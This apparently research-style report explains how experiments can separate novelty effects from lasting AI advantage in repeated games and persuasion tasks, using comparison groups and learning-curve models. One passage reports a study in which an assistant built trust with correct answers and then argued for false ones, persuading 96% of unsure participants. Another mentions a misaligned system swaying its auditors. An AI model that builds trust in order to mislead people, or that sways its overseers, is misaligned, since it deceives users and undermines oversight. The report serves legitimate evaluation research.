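# Novelty Effects and Lasting Advantage in Repeated Games Between Humans and AI: How Experiments Tell Them Apart

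## What an early win rate measures

Researchers set people against artificial intelligence (AI) systems in games to judge how well the systems can bluff, bargain or persuade. Many participants have never used the system before, so a high early score may come from its skill or from their unfamiliarity with it. A novelty effect is the part of the AI's measured advantage that disappears as people gain experience of that AI. The durable advantage is what remains once motivated people have had ample chance to learn about it.

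In this report, a round is one scored game, hand, question or conversation, and a session is a block of rounds played in one sitting. Exposure is how much a person has already played or talked with a given AI, measured in rounds or sessions. A policy is the rule, fixed or random, that a player uses to choose its next move or message based on what it has seen. In a repeated game the same players meet over many rounds, so each can adjust its policy to what the other did earlier.

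Games suit this kind of measurement because the rules settle who won. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* describes games as an objective proving ground whose difficulty rises with the level of the competition. Game Arena is a public platform where AI models play strategic games. It began with chess, where both players see the whole board, and has since added poker and Werewolf, a party game in which some players hide their role and try to talk the others out of suspecting them. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* notes that Werewolf is also useful for safety research because it tests whether models can detect manipulation, without real-world consequences. Since the contestants in Game Arena are models, its rankings don't show how people would adapt.

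Manipulation is harder to score by the rules of a game. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define it as influence that bypasses a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, and treat it as the harmful part of persuasion. They object to game-theoretic benchmarks and simulated users because an attempt at manipulation succeeds only if a real person changes their mind. Their nine studies had 10,101 participants, who stated a belief, either read static cards or talked with a model for at least five exchanges, and then made choices with real stakes. Google DeepMind reported results from this method in Gemini 3 Pro's model card, the technical summary published with a release.

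If a model's success depends partly on the person it plays with, that success can change with every round as the person learns about the model. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, point out that participants in persuasion studies are often meeting the AI for the first time and have had no chance to adapt to it. Existing results could therefore overstate or understate real-world effects.

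A win rate becomes an advantage only against a benchmark. In an evenly matched two-player game the benchmark is half the rounds; in a persuasion task it is usually what a human persuader achieves. The human has to be trying, which is why Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2026), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid theirs for success: unmotivated people make a weak comparison and may inflate the AI's apparent superiority. Write A(k) for the AI's advantage over people who have already played k rounds against it, N for the novelty effect and D for the durable advantage. Then, with everything except people's experience of the AI held constant,

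A(0) = D + N

and an experiment that stops after one round observes only the left-hand side. Take an illustrative lead of 12 points. It could be 12 points of durable advantage and no novelty, or 2 and 10. It could also be 15 and minus 3, if people become easier to beat as they get used to the AI.

### What is new to a newcomer

The most obvious novelty is the opponent. A poker player cannot judge well when to call without knowing how often the opponent bluffs, and learns this only by playing hands. This is also true against human opponents, but people have years of experience of how other people bluff, which may help them less against a machine.

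The task or the interface may also be new. In *Novelty and Primacy*, Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) describe a Microsoft experiment in which a new button on the msn.com homepage drew 28% more clicks than the one it replaced. The lead shrank day by day, they believe because confused users worked out that the button now did something else. Similarly, a person in a game experiment may lose the opening rounds because they have misread the scoring. Such losses would wear off against any opponent, so strictly they are not part of the AI's novelty effect, but they still raise its early win rate unless the experiment's design removes them.

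The participant's state of mind can also raise or lower the AI's early win rate. Someone in awe of the machine defers to it, which raises the rate. This would fit four experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which reliance on AI advisers tended to start high and fall only with evidence of inaccuracy, although good arguments from the first message would produce the same high start. By contrast, a person who concentrates hard for the first ten rounds against a computer and then tires will make the AI look weaker early on than it does later.

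In persuasion, finally, the AI's style may itself be new to people. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, Anthropic's AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 70 words per chat to quiz takers, against 14 for human persuaders, and used words of total certainty such as "absolutely" more heavily. The model's lead over paid humans narrowed across ten questions, and the researchers suggest one possible reason is that participants grew attuned to this style. Exposure is hard to count because models from different companies may write alike. Someone who has used chatbots daily for a year may find a newly released model's style familiar without ever having used that model.

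### Five things that can move a win rate

Suppose the AI's win rate does change from round to round. People learning about the AI is only one explanation. Sadeghi and colleagues give a compact model for the corresponding problem in software trials, where a company shows a new feature to some users (the treatment group) and withholds it from others (the control group). The expected value of some measure at time t, such as clicks per user, is

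μ(t) = α + β(t) + [τ + δ(t − t₀)] × I

Here α is a starting level, and β(t) is the effect of time on all users. τ is the treatment effect at first contact, and δ is the change caused by users learning about the feature, which varies with the time since they first encountered it at t₀. I is 1 for the treatment group and 0 for the control group. Because β(t) affects both groups equally, subtracting one group's average from the other's removes it.

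Contests between people and AI need more terms, because the AI may change and players may leave. One way to keep the accounts, proposed here as an adaptation of that model, is to write the win rate observed in round t as

W(t) = W₁ − L(t) − G(t) + U(t) + S(t) + ε(t)

where W₁ is the AI's expected win rate in the first round, and L, G, U and S all start at zero.

| Term | What changes | Design feature that addresses it |
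|---|---|---|
| L(t) | People learn this AI's habits and style, or lose their awe of it | A comparison group with equal practice at the game but less exposure to the AI |
| G(t) | People get better at the game and the interface (or tire, which makes the term negative) | Practice before the first scored round, and a group that plays as many rounds against other opponents |
| U(t) | The AI changes | A frozen policy: the same weights, prompt, settings and stored memory for the whole evaluation |
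| S(t) | The sample changes, because some people leave or play less | Pay for finishing, and an analysis that accounts for everyone who started |
| ε(t) | Luck in the cards, the questions and the pairings | More people and more rounds, with an interval around every estimate |

The term of interest, L(t), includes opponent-specific learning, which is what a person learns about one particular opponent as distinct from getting better at the game, and any loss of awe. The novelty effect N is the level at which L(t) flattens out.

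If an AI wins 60% of first rounds against people and 52% of thirtieth rounds, the trend alone does not show why. The whole 8-point fall could be novelty wearing off as people learn the AI's habits. It could equally come from people learning the game and nothing about this AI, in which case they would have improved as much by playing one another. A steady win rate is also inconclusive, because people may gain 8 points by learning the AI's habits while its developers restore 8 points by fixing them. This could happen with a system like Libratus, a poker program that patched its own strategy overnight during its 2017 match against professionals.

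The sample term is easy to overlook because its effect can look like learning. If the weakest players get discouraged and quit, the AI's win rate falls although nobody has improved. Sadeghi and colleagues describe the same problem in software experiments, where the users who accumulate five days of exposure are probably the most loyal ones. If loyal users respond differently to a feature, the average effect changes with exposure even when no individual's response does. Chance is also a problem in their data. In the msn.com experiment, the effect on total clicks was 0.244 on the first day, with a confidence interval from 0.129 to 0.360 that overlapped the interval for almost every later day. It was therefore hard to establish a decline by comparing one day with another, even though the decline looked clear on a graph.

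Adding the terms is itself a simplification, because G and L probably reinforce each other as practice at the game helps people notice an opponent's habits. Sadeghi and colleagues defend their linear form as a first approximation. The same defence can be made here, but it gets weaker the longer people play.

### When the early figure is too low

Early results may understate the AI's lasting advantage as well as overstate it. Sadeghi and colleagues use "primacy" for an effect that grows as people adopt a new technology, which corresponds to a negative N in the notation above. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect something similar in persuasion. People might become more susceptible to an AI that they use often, that has proved accurate in some field, or to which they have become emotionally attached.

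The evidence for such growth is mixed. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) cites a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI more over time, even though they recognised its flaws. The same paper also raises the question of how months of use affect people's own judgement. If that judgement weakens, people would become easier to persuade even without trusting the AI more. Habituation theory instead predicts that impact falls as repeated exposure reduces novelty. However, *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026), a 28-day study of 31 people who used AI simulations of their future selves to encourage exercise, reports early acceleration followed by a plateau.

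Jones and colleagues come closest to a direct test. In their first experiment, participants discussed reasoning questions with an AI and then saw the correct answer. Over four conversations, an assistant that was always right went from winning 80% of disagreements to winning 95%, while one that was always wrong dropped from 56% to 35%. This analysis was exploratory. In a later experiment with a planned comparison, a helpful AI's rate rose from 83% in the first conversation to 90% in the last. The rise was not statistically significant, although a starting rate of 83% left little room for improvement. The effect of a good record is clearer at the end of the first experiment, when the assistant, after four correct answers, argued for a false one to 24 of the participants on questions they felt unsure about and persuaded 96% of them. A first-round measurement cannot detect an AI that builds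 trust and then uses it to mislead people.

Whether an effect grows or shrinks with repeated exposure is also a separate question from how long the effect of a single conversation lasts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, re-surveyed participants five to ten months after an AI had argued with them about policy, and found that its effect on their attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. That decline comes from forgetting or other influences, and it doesn't show whether a second conversation would have worked as well as the first. The researchers leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effect.

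### Newcomers, regulars and people looking for weaknesses

Whether an early win rate is misleading depends on the question. It is the right number for judging whether an AI beats newcomers. This matters for scams and covert influence campaigns, because the target may talk to the system only once, and any advantage the AI gains from being unfamiliar is part of the danger. Hackenburg and colleagues give a fairly strong answer to this question for text-based persuasion, since their AI systems outdid elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points and the AI's advantage held in participants' first session.

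Whether the AI beats experienced people matters for an assistant that someone consults every day, or a purchasing bot that negotiates with the same suppliers each month, and the relevant quantity is D. Experience needs to be defined, though, because people can accumulate exposure without learning much from it. When Jones and colleagues withheld the correct answers, an assistant that had been wrong four times out of four was as persuasive in the fifth conversation as one that had been right every time (89% against 90%). Many real settings likewise give no prompt feedback on whether the advice was good.

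A harder test is whether the AI beats people who are trying to find its weaknesses. Anyone who relies on an AI to bid, bargain or defend a network has to expect opponents who study it. Competent auditors also look for faults, and Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that a system with misaligned objectives could sway the people auditing it. The relevant measure is exploitability, which is how much more a policy would lose to the best possible counter-strategy than optimal play would. An average result against ordinary players, however experienced, may not reveal it, because a policy with one serious gap that nobody finds by accident will keep winning until somebody searches for the gap.

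## Comparison groups that isolate learning about the AI

An experiment can't isolate a novelty effect just by comparing the AI's early win rate with its later win rate against the same people, because learning about the AI is only one of the five things that can change a win rate.

Running the experiment for longer does not solve this. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, which draws on software trials, lists survivorship bias, selection bias and merely perceived trends as hazards of long runs. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe another problem in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, which studied whether people gradually learn to ignore the advertisements on Google's search pages. Such slow changes in behaviour are often much smaller than the immediate effect of a new feature, so a small shift in that effect, because of the season or an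 update elsewhere in the system, can swamp them. The researchers found it practically impossible to correct for these shifts with statistical models, partly because they could not predict which outside factors would interact with the new feature. They had more success changing the design to compare people who were seeing the same thing on the same day and differed only in what they had seen before.

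### Staggered exposure

Hohnhold and colleagues began with an ordinary A/B test, in which some randomly chosen users get the existing version of a product (A) and others get a new one (B). When the test ended, they gave both groups the same version. Any difference in behaviour during this "post-period" had to come from the groups' different experiences during the test. But this method gives no result until the treatment is over, which can take several months.

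To track learning as it happened, they drew a random batch of users each day from a large pool that almost always saw A, and showed that batch B. Comparing these newcomers with people who had been seeing B all along showed each day how experience had changed behaviour. The method is called cookie-cookie-day because Google usually identifies users by their browser cookies. Across ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level and settled there.

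A poker player who has spent an evening against an AI cannot become a newcomer again, whereas a web user who sees a new feature for one day can return to the pool with little harm. Experiments with AI opponents therefore need staggered exposure, in the form that Sadeghi and colleagues describe as a ladder. The experimenter randomly divides people into groups, and each group starts the treatment at a different time and then stays with it.

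Write T(s, t) for the average result at time t in the group that first met the treatment at time s. The model of software trials in the previous section gives it an expected value of

α + β(t) + τ + δ(t − s)

with δ(0) = 0, because nobody has learned anything at first contact. Now take the group that started at time 1 and subtract the group that is only just starting at time t:

T(1, t) − T(t, t)

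The starting level α, the date effect β(t) and the first-contact effect τ are the same for both groups, so they cancel. The average difference between the groups is therefore δ(t − 1), the effect of t − 1 periods of experience.

This design works only if start times are assigned at random and people stay in their assigned group. Online, someone who clears their cookies may be counted as a newcomer, and in a game experiment, someone may sign up again under another name. One person's experience also must not affect another person's results. This is a serious concern in games because a player who finds a trick may post it. The late groups then start with some knowledge they aren't supposed to have, so the experimenter underestimates the learning.

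Splitting people into many groups also makes the estimate less precise. With n people in k equal groups, its variance is 2kσ²/n, where σ² is the variance of one person's result in one period, so doubling the number of groups doubles the variance. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) recovers some of the lost precision by using every suitable pair of groups. In a game experiment, people who started in session 1 and people who started in session 2 would give one estimate of a session's worth of experience when both play in session 2. People who started in sessions 2 and 3 would give another in session 3, and so on. The method averages these estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones. In 100 simulated trials built on the click records of 41,768 users, it halved the average width of the confidence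 interval, from 0.76 to 0.38.

Long exposure requires time as well as participants. Google's long-term studies usually ran for about three months each. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) proposes saving time by predicting the long-term effect of a new trial from its early data and a large collection of completed trials. Most researchers who study people playing against AI systems don't have as many past trials to draw on as a big software company does, so for now they have to observe long-term play directly.

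### Difference-in-differences

An experimenter has to plan staggered exposure before the first participant arrives. Microsoft runs more than a thousand trials a month, and Sadeghi and colleagues wanted a method that would work on an ordinary trial with one treatment group and one control group. Their difference-in-differences estimator takes the treatment group's change over time and subtracts the control group's change. If C(t) is the control group's average at time t, the estimate is

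[T(1, t) − T(1, 1)] − [C(t) − C(1)]

Under the model, the treatment group changes by β(t) − β(1) + δ(t − 1) and the control group by β(t) − β(1). The difference is again δ(t − 1).

This method needs only two groups, and it compares people with their own earlier results, which removes stable differences between them. Its variance is 8(1 − ρ)σ²/n, where ρ is the correlation between one person's results in two periods. It is more precise than the ladder whenever ρ is greater than 1 − k/4, so any positive correlation is enough if the ladder has four or more groups. That advantage seems to depend on everyone starting together. In simulations by Simionato and colleagues, people joined on different days, and the difference-in-differences estimate excluded those who joined late. Its intervals had an average width of 1.08, compared with 0.76 for cookie-cookie-day.

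The method also needs the stronger assumption that the treatment's effect at first contact is the same on every date. If a feature works better at weekends, difference-in-differences will count the weekend effect as learning, whereas the ladder avoids this by comparing both groups on the same day. Sadeghi and colleagues answer that interactions between treatment and date are rarely large enough to matter in practice. This is hard to reconcile with Google's experience, unless the learning at Google was weaker, since a drift that is negligible beside a strong novelty effect may well hide a weak one.

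The msn.com experiment shows what the estimator can add. It replaced a button that opened Outlook.com with one that opened Microsoft's Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28% and overall clicks on the page by 4.7%, which looked like a success. But clicks on the neighbouring button also rose, by 27%, perhaps because puzzled users were checking whether the other buttons still worked. Day-by-day comparisons could not establish that the effect was fading, so Sadeghi and colleagues split each user's time in the experiment into an earlier and a later half and applied the estimator to those. For total clicks the estimate was negative, with a p-value of 0.0083, meaning that a result this extreme would occur less than 1% of the time if users had learned nothing. Using two halves instead of many days greatly increases statistical power and includes users who joined late, but it shows only that the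 effect changed, not where it would have settled. Microsoft stopped the trial midway to spare its users, so the final effect is unknown.

Their other example calls for more caution. After an update, an application showed about 300,000 users a special page on first launch, while a similar number saw the regular page with a small notice. Users shown the special page viewed the regular page 5.07% less over the first three days, but only 1.23% less in the third week, a gap too small to distinguish from zero. The estimator detected significant "user-learning" in the first week and none afterwards. However, the special page replaced the regular one only on the first launch, so the gap would probably have faded even if nobody had learned anything. The estimator picks up any change in the effect with time since first contact, whether or not learning caused it. In games against an AI, the AI's own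 memory can cause such a change, because a program that builds up a profile of each player will produce a trend unrelated to what the player has learned.

### The two methods applied to human-AI play

Suppose an experimenter randomly divides newcomers to a card game into two groups. The early group plays the AI in both periods, and the late group plays other people in period 1 and the AI in period 2.

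| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Plays the AI, which wins 65% | Plays the AI, which wins 57% |
| Late | Plays other people | Plays the AI, which wins 63% |

The AI's win rate against the early group falls by 8 points, from 65% in period 1 to 57% in period 2. General practice accounts for 2 of those points, because the AI wins 63% against the late group, who know the game but not the AI. The other 6 points are opponent-specific learning. So among people with one period of practice, the AI's lead over an even score falls from 13 points to 7 as they get to know it. The lead might fall further with more play, which longer experiments and fitted curves could test.

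The 6-point difference is more reliable than the 2-point difference because it compares groups that play the same AI at the same time. An update to the AI between the periods would largely cancel out, unless it removed the patterns that the early group had learned to exploit. The 2-point difference compares one period with another, so it would include the effect of any update. If each percentage came from 1,000 independent rounds, the 95% margin of error on each difference would be about 4 points, and only the 6-point difference would exceed it. Rounds by the same person are not independent, so the real margins would be wider.

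Attributing even the 6 points to learning about the AI assumes that players learn the game as well from human opponents as from the AI. They may learn more from a strong AI that punishes every mistake, in which case some of the 6 points come from general practice. The late group may also pick up habits from human opponents that backfire against the AI, which would raise the 63% and again exaggerate the opponent-specific learning. Having the late group play a different AI of similar strength in period 1 would reduce both problems, if the experimenter can find one. Drop-out among the most heavily exposed players can also distort the gap.

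### Why a human-only control group can hide practice

It is tempting to leave the late group with human opponents throughout and apply the difference-in-differences formula. In a symmetric game, where both players have the same role and the same chances, this fails. Every win for one member of the group is a loss for another, so the group's average win rate is 50% in period 1 and still 50% in period 2, however much everyone has improved. The estimate becomes

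(57 − 65) − (50 − 50) = −8

and the 2 points of practice count as learning about the AI. Microsoft's control groups did not have this problem, because one user's click does not take a click away from another.

Games with unequal roles are a partial exception. In a persuasion task between humans, the compliance rate (the share of answers that match what the persuader argued for) can rise or fall over time. But it depends on the skill of both sides, so it stays the same if persuaders get better at arguing as fast as their targets get better at resisting.

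Staggered exposure avoids the difficulty because the late group eventually plays the same AI. Another solution is to measure skill on a scale that doesn't depend on the opponent. In chess, a strong program can grade each move. *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* uses Stockfish 17, a free engine with an estimated rating above 3,600, compared with 2,839 for the highest-rated human at the time. Two players who improve together will still split their games evenly, but their grades will go up. The grades need care, as *Computers and chess masters* points out, because an error worth two pawns is a serious blunder in a balanced position but irrelevant in a decided one. Some analysts therefore compare only balanced positions.

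Engine grades could also help separate the two kinds of learning, though this use is a proposal. Stockfish's grades are based on both sides replying as well as possible, but a player who has found a weakness in one particular AI may win with moves that would be poor against a perfect opponent. If the AI's win rate falls while the grades of its opponents' moves stay level, opponent-specific learning is the more likely explanation. Grading is harder in poker and other games with hidden information, because good play includes randomising and the result of one hand is weak evidence of whether a bluff was wise. In those games, the experimenter could instead pair practised members of the human-only group with newcomers. A practised player who wins well over half of those rounds has improved at the game.

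### The switch test

Unlike staggered exposure, which compares people with different histories, the switch test changes the opponent for the same people. They play one AI for a long time, and late in the experiment the experimenter substitutes a different AI of equal strength. General practice should still help against the replacement, but knowledge of the old AI's habits should help much less. A rebound in the AI's win rate therefore indicates opponent-specific learning. In the illustrative example above, a replacement introduced during period 2 would win 63% if none of that knowledge carried over and 57% if all of it did.

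Matching two AIs in strength is difficult, but the experimenter can cancel out a difference by switching some people from the first AI to the second and others from the second to the first. Suppose AI X is 4 points stronger than AI Y. By the end of the first stage, X wins 59% and Y wins 55% against the people who have got to know them. After the switch, Y wins 61% against the people who had learned X, and X wins 65% against the people who had learned Y. The rebound is 2 points for people who moved from X to Y and 10 points for those who moved from Y to X. Averaging the two cancels out the difference in strength and gives a rebound of 6 points.

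The switch should come late because people need time to learn the first opponent's habits before a switch can take that advantage away. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* notes that in earlier research with patterned computer opponents, players' advantages typically became visible only after tens of rounds. Switching after ten rounds might produce no rebound simply because nobody had learned those habits yet.

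A missing rebound is ambiguous even after long play. In *The Effects of Prior Learned Strategies on Updating an Opponent's Strategy* (2014), people played rock-paper-scissors against a computer that either favoured certain moves or based its play on theirs, and then switched its strategy. In general, the more similar the new strategy was to the old one, the more efficiently people adjusted. So if X and Y have the same weakness, what people learned about X may also work against Y, and they may show no rebound even though they did learn about their opponent. For a clear test, the replacement should be as strong as the original and play in a visibly different way. The experimenter should check this difference in advance by having both programs play the same set of positions or hands.

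A rebound can also come from surprise. Terada and Yamada (2017), in *Mind-Reading and Behavior-Reading against Agents with and without Anthropomorphic Features*, had 85 students play a matching game in which each player secretly chose heads or tails, with every sixth round worth 20 times as much. For the first three games, the opponent followed a simple pattern. In the next twelve games, it broke the pattern in the sixth round, always in the same way, so a player who noticed could profit. People tended to exploit this new regularity when the opponent was a laptop or a robot, but they mixed their choices when it looked human, as one would against someone who might change again. How people respond to a switch therefore depends partly on what they think they are playing against.

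Two proposed comparison groups would help here. One keeps playing the original AI, which shows whether tiredness or a break in play would have raised the AI's win rate anyway. The other group gets a sham switch to the same AI under a new name. If the AI's win rate also jumps for this group, that part of the rebound comes from the announcement unsettling people rather than from a loss of useful knowledge.

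*Game-Specific and Player-Specific Knowledge Combine to Drive Transfer of Learning Between Games* sets out a related plan in which people play two different games in a row, with either the same computer agent or a new one in the second game. An advantage that appears only with the same agent comes from knowledge of that agent. Changing the game helps to rule out the possibility that people merely memorised a winning sequence of moves, which would not fit the new game.

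### Order effects, counterbalancing and carry-over

When one person meets several opponents, the results may depend on who came first, which is called an order effect. In the illustrative example, an experimenter who always put human opponents before the AI would record the AI's win rate at first contact as 63%, and one who started with the AI would record 65%. Order can also affect trust. *Cognitive Model of Trust Dynamics Predicts Human Behavior* (Collins, Juvina and Gluck, 2016) cites earlier research in which bad experiences damaged trust more at the start of a relationship than later. An AI that makes an obvious mistake in its first conversation may do worse for the rest of the session than one that makes the same mistake near the end.

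The usual remedy is counterbalancing, or randomly assigning equal numbers of people to different orders. Two opponents allow only two orders, but with more opponents researchers often use a Latin square, a set of orders in which each opponent appears once in every position. *A micro-genesis account of longer-form reinforcement learning in structured and unstructured environments* used one for rock-paper-scissors experiments in which people faced an opponent with no exploitable pattern and another that either had a pattern or tried to exploit people's own patterns. When the opponent played one move two-thirds of the time, the researchers also varied which move it was, so that a general human preference for Rock, for example, could not be mistaken for learning.

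A small Latin square can balance each opponent's position without balancing which opponent comes before it. For opponents X, Y and Z, the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY put each of them once in every position, but Y never comes immediately before X. If playing Y makes people better or worse against X, an experiment is unlikely to detect it with these three orders but could with all six possible orders.

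Carry-over, the influence of an earlier opponent or game on later play, is the harder problem. Collins and colleagues describe earlier experiments with the prisoner's dilemma and the game of chicken, which reward co-operation in different ways. People co-operated more in the prisoner's dilemma when they had played chicken first. In their own study, 320 people played two 50-round games with a computer agent that kept the same strategy. Some played both games, in one order or the other, and some played the same game twice. Without the groups that repeated a game as a baseline, it would be hard to separate the influence of a different first game from that of 50 rounds of practice with the agent.

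Counterbalancing averages carry-over across the two orders but cannot remove it, and the average is misleading when one order produces much more carry-over than the other. Suppose that meeting a predictable opponent first teaches people to look for patterns and cuts the next AI's win rate by 6 points, while the reverse order has no effect (the numbers are again illustrative). The average effect is 3 points, which is wrong for both orders. A medical trial can leave a gap between treatments for the first drug to leave the body, but players may still remember a trick after a week. It is safer to report each order separately and to take first-contact win rates only from people who met that AI before any other opponent.

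## Modelling the learning curve

Comparison groups show how much people have reduced an AI's early lead by the end of an experiment, but not where the decline would stop. To estimate that, researchers can fit a learning curve, an equation relating the AI's win rate to people's exposure to it. The estimate is the curve's asymptote, the level at which it flattens out.

A simple equation for the probability that the AI wins is

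p(t) = a + B·exp(−t/τ)

where t is the number of rounds the person has already played against the AI, so t = 0 in the first round. The letter τ now stands for a length of time, whereas in the model of software trials it stood for the effect at first contact.

Suppose that a is 52%, B is 12 points and τ is 20 rounds. The asymptote a is the share of rounds the AI would still win against people who had played it for a very long time. In an evenly matched game, 52% is a durable advantage of 2 points. B is the initial excess over the asymptote, so the AI wins 64% of first rounds. If people's learning about the AI is the only thing that changes, B is the novelty effect. The learning time τ sets how fast the excess declines. It halves after about 14 rounds, shrinks to 37% (4.4 points) after 20 rounds, and to 5% (0.6 points) after 60.

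An exponential curve implies that every round removes the same share of whatever excess remains, which is about 5% in this example. A power curve,

p(t) = a + B·(1 + t)^(−c)

implies that the share gets smaller as experience grows. If a and B stay the same and c is 0.256, the power curve also loses half its excess in 14 rounds. But after 60 rounds it still has 4.2 points left, and it takes more than 100,000 rounds to get down to 0.6. Two researchers who agreed about the first 14 rounds could therefore disagree completely about whether an experienced opponent is someone with 60 rounds of play or someone with a lifetime of it.

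In both of these curves, people learn fastest at the start, so neither suits a player who loses steadily for a while and then suddenly finds a counter-strategy. A more natural model for such a player is a change-point model, in which the AI's win probability is a + B until round K and a from then on. If a poker program always folds to a second raise and someone notices this in round 23, the AI's win rate against that person might drop from 64% to 52% at once. Real players may go through several such changes, with gradual improvement in between. Harring, Strazzeri and Blozis (2020), in *Piecewise latent growth models*, extend the standard statistical models of individual change to allow three phases and curved change within a phase.

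### Averages that no individual follows

Psychologists have argued for decades about which of these shapes describes practice. Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018) recount the dispute in *Refining the Law of Practice*. In 1981, Newell and Rosenbloom examined 15 experiments on how people get faster at tasks ranging from motor skills to problem solving. They averaged each data set across participants, and a power curve fitted better than an exponential curve every time. This "power law of practice" shaped many theories of learning. In 2000, Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort fitted a separate curve to each participant in each condition of 17 data sets, and the exponential curve fitted better in most cases.

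Both results can be true because an average of exponential curves need not be exponential. Suppose half the players have a learning time of 5 rounds and the other half 50, and the AI starts with an excess of 12 points against everyone. The average excess falls by about 10% in the first round, mostly because the fast learners are improving. By round 40 the fast learners have almost nothing left to learn, and the average falls by only 2% per round. This slowing percentage decline is characteristic of a power curve, even though the excess against each player falls by the same percentage every round. If people's learning rates follow a gamma distribution (a standard choice for positive quantities that vary a lot), the average of their exponential curves is exactly a power curve.

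Averaging can also turn sudden discoveries into a smooth curve. Suppose each player who hasn't yet found the AI's weakness has a 5% chance of finding it in each round, and nobody learns gradually. The average win rate is then a + B × 0.95^t, an exponential curve with a learning time of 19.5 rounds. It looks almost identical to the first example, although each player's win rate changes in a single step. After 20 rounds, 64% of the players have found the weakness and the rest are doing as badly as on the first day. If one player then posts the trick online, the AI could lose its whole excess in an afternoon, which a model of gradual learning would not predict.

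Evans and colleagues went back to the same 17 data sets to deal with two possible objections to the 2000 result. The exponential curve might have won only because it is more flexible, and a period of slow learning at the start might have put the power curve at a disadvantage, since it falls so steeply there. They therefore added a delay to both curves and chose between the models with a criterion that penalises flexibility. An exponential curve won in 15 of the 17 data sets, and the ordinary power curve in none. A version with a delay won in 13. In the notation above, their delayed exponential curve is

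p(t) = a + B·(1 + q)/(q + exp(t/τ))

where q = 0 gives the ordinary exponential curve and a larger q gives a longer delay. With the illustrative values of a, B and τ and a q of 10, the AI's win rate slips only from 64% to 63.3% over the first ten rounds of experience, and takes 50 rounds instead of 14 to lose half its excess. A steady early win rate may therefore mean only that people haven't got going yet.

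Sudden improvements also appear in real data when researchers look at one person at a time. In *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, Donner and Hardy (2015) analysed 25,280 curves from the brain-training site Lumosity, each with 500 scores on one of four tasks. A single power curve explained over 99% of the variation in the average scores, but the most common result for individuals was two or three separate curves joined end to end. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection*, a single smooth curve best described only 14% to 22% of participants, depending on the task. Scores dropped immediately after 78% of the transitions between curves, but within 50 exercises the new curve had overtaken the old one over 80% of the time. Donner and Hardy interpret this as people switching to a strategy that is better in the long run but takes some getting used to.

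They also found that pieces of power curve fitted slightly better than pieces of exponential curve, explaining 90.57% of the variance against 90.43%. Allowing breaks at all improved the fit much more. In all these studies people practised tasks alone, and the measure was usually speed. Beating an AI opponent probably depends more on discovering patterns in its play, which makes sudden changes in performance more likely, but this is an inference from the nature of the task.

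Wins and losses are a poor way to detect such a change in one person. An experimenter would need roughly 270 rounds before the change and another 270 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the win rate from 64% to 52%. The player's moves may be easier to use. If someone who has hardly ever raised twice starts doing it in every hand, the discovery will be obvious long before it can be confirmed from the win rate.

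### Building a multilevel model

A multilevel (or hierarchical) model fits a curve for each person while estimating how the curves vary across people. Evans and colleagues used one for response times. Cochrane and Green (2021), in *Assessing the functions underlying learning using by-trial and by-participant models*, fitted curves to individuals' right and wrong answers in a visual task, trial by trial. The proposal below combines the two approaches for games against an AI.

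The first step is to model each round as a win or a loss. If a curve gives the AI a 60% chance of winning a round, the curve scores ln 0.6 = −0.51 when the AI wins and ln 0.4 = −0.92 when it loses. The best-fitting curve has the highest total score over all rounds. Many researchers would first average the rounds into blocks of, say, 50. Cochrane and Green object that this treats performance as constant within a block, which hides the fast changes that are most likely at the beginning.

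Next, each person i gets an asymptote aᵢ, an initial excess Bᵢ and a learning time τᵢ. Fitting these separately for each person would not work with short records, because a win rate from 20 rounds has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way. Fitting one curve to everyone would bring back the averaging problem. The multilevel model instead assumes that the individual values come from a population, whose mean and spread it estimates from the data.

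The result is partial pooling, which means that the model pulls each person's estimate towards the group's, and pulls harder when it has less data on that person. In the simplest case, the weight on a person's own result is

w = σ²/(σ² + s²/n)

where σ² is the variance between people, s² the variance of a single round and n the number of rounds. Suppose the AI wins 52% of late rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points between people, and it has won 14 of 20 late rounds against one player. The weight is then one-sixth, and the estimate for that player is 55% instead of 70%. If the AI had won 140 of 200, the weight would be two-thirds and the estimate 64%.

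Partial pooling depends on a reasonable assumption about how players vary. If a third of the players have found a trick and the others never will, a bell-shaped distribution of asymptotes will pull the estimates for both groups towards a middle value that describes neither. A model with two groups would be better.

People forget between sessions. One simple way to model this is to replace t with effective experience x, which goes up by 1 after every round and shrinks to a fraction f of its value at each break. Suppose a player stops after 30 rounds and retains 70% of that experience, so that x falls from 30 to 21. On the illustrative curve, the AI's win rate would rise from 54.7% just before the break to 56.2% just after it. A model without forgetting might overestimate the asymptote because of that rebound. Rest can have the opposite effect, since tired players may come back sharper. A separate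 term for each round's position within its session can help distinguish forgetting from rest.

Finally, the model should include the difficulty of each round. A strong hand helps the AI win at poker, and an obscure question makes people easier to persuade. If the hard questions happen to come late, the AI will seem to gain from people's experience. The experimenter should randomize the order of questions or deals for each person, use the same ones for many people, and estimate the difficulty of each in the model. Keeping the overall difficulty constant also helps. Cochrane and Green warn that when a program adjusts the difficulty to the learner, the effects of the person's answers, the amount of practice and the difficulty become hard to separate. Game platforms that match improving players with tougher opponents have the same problem.

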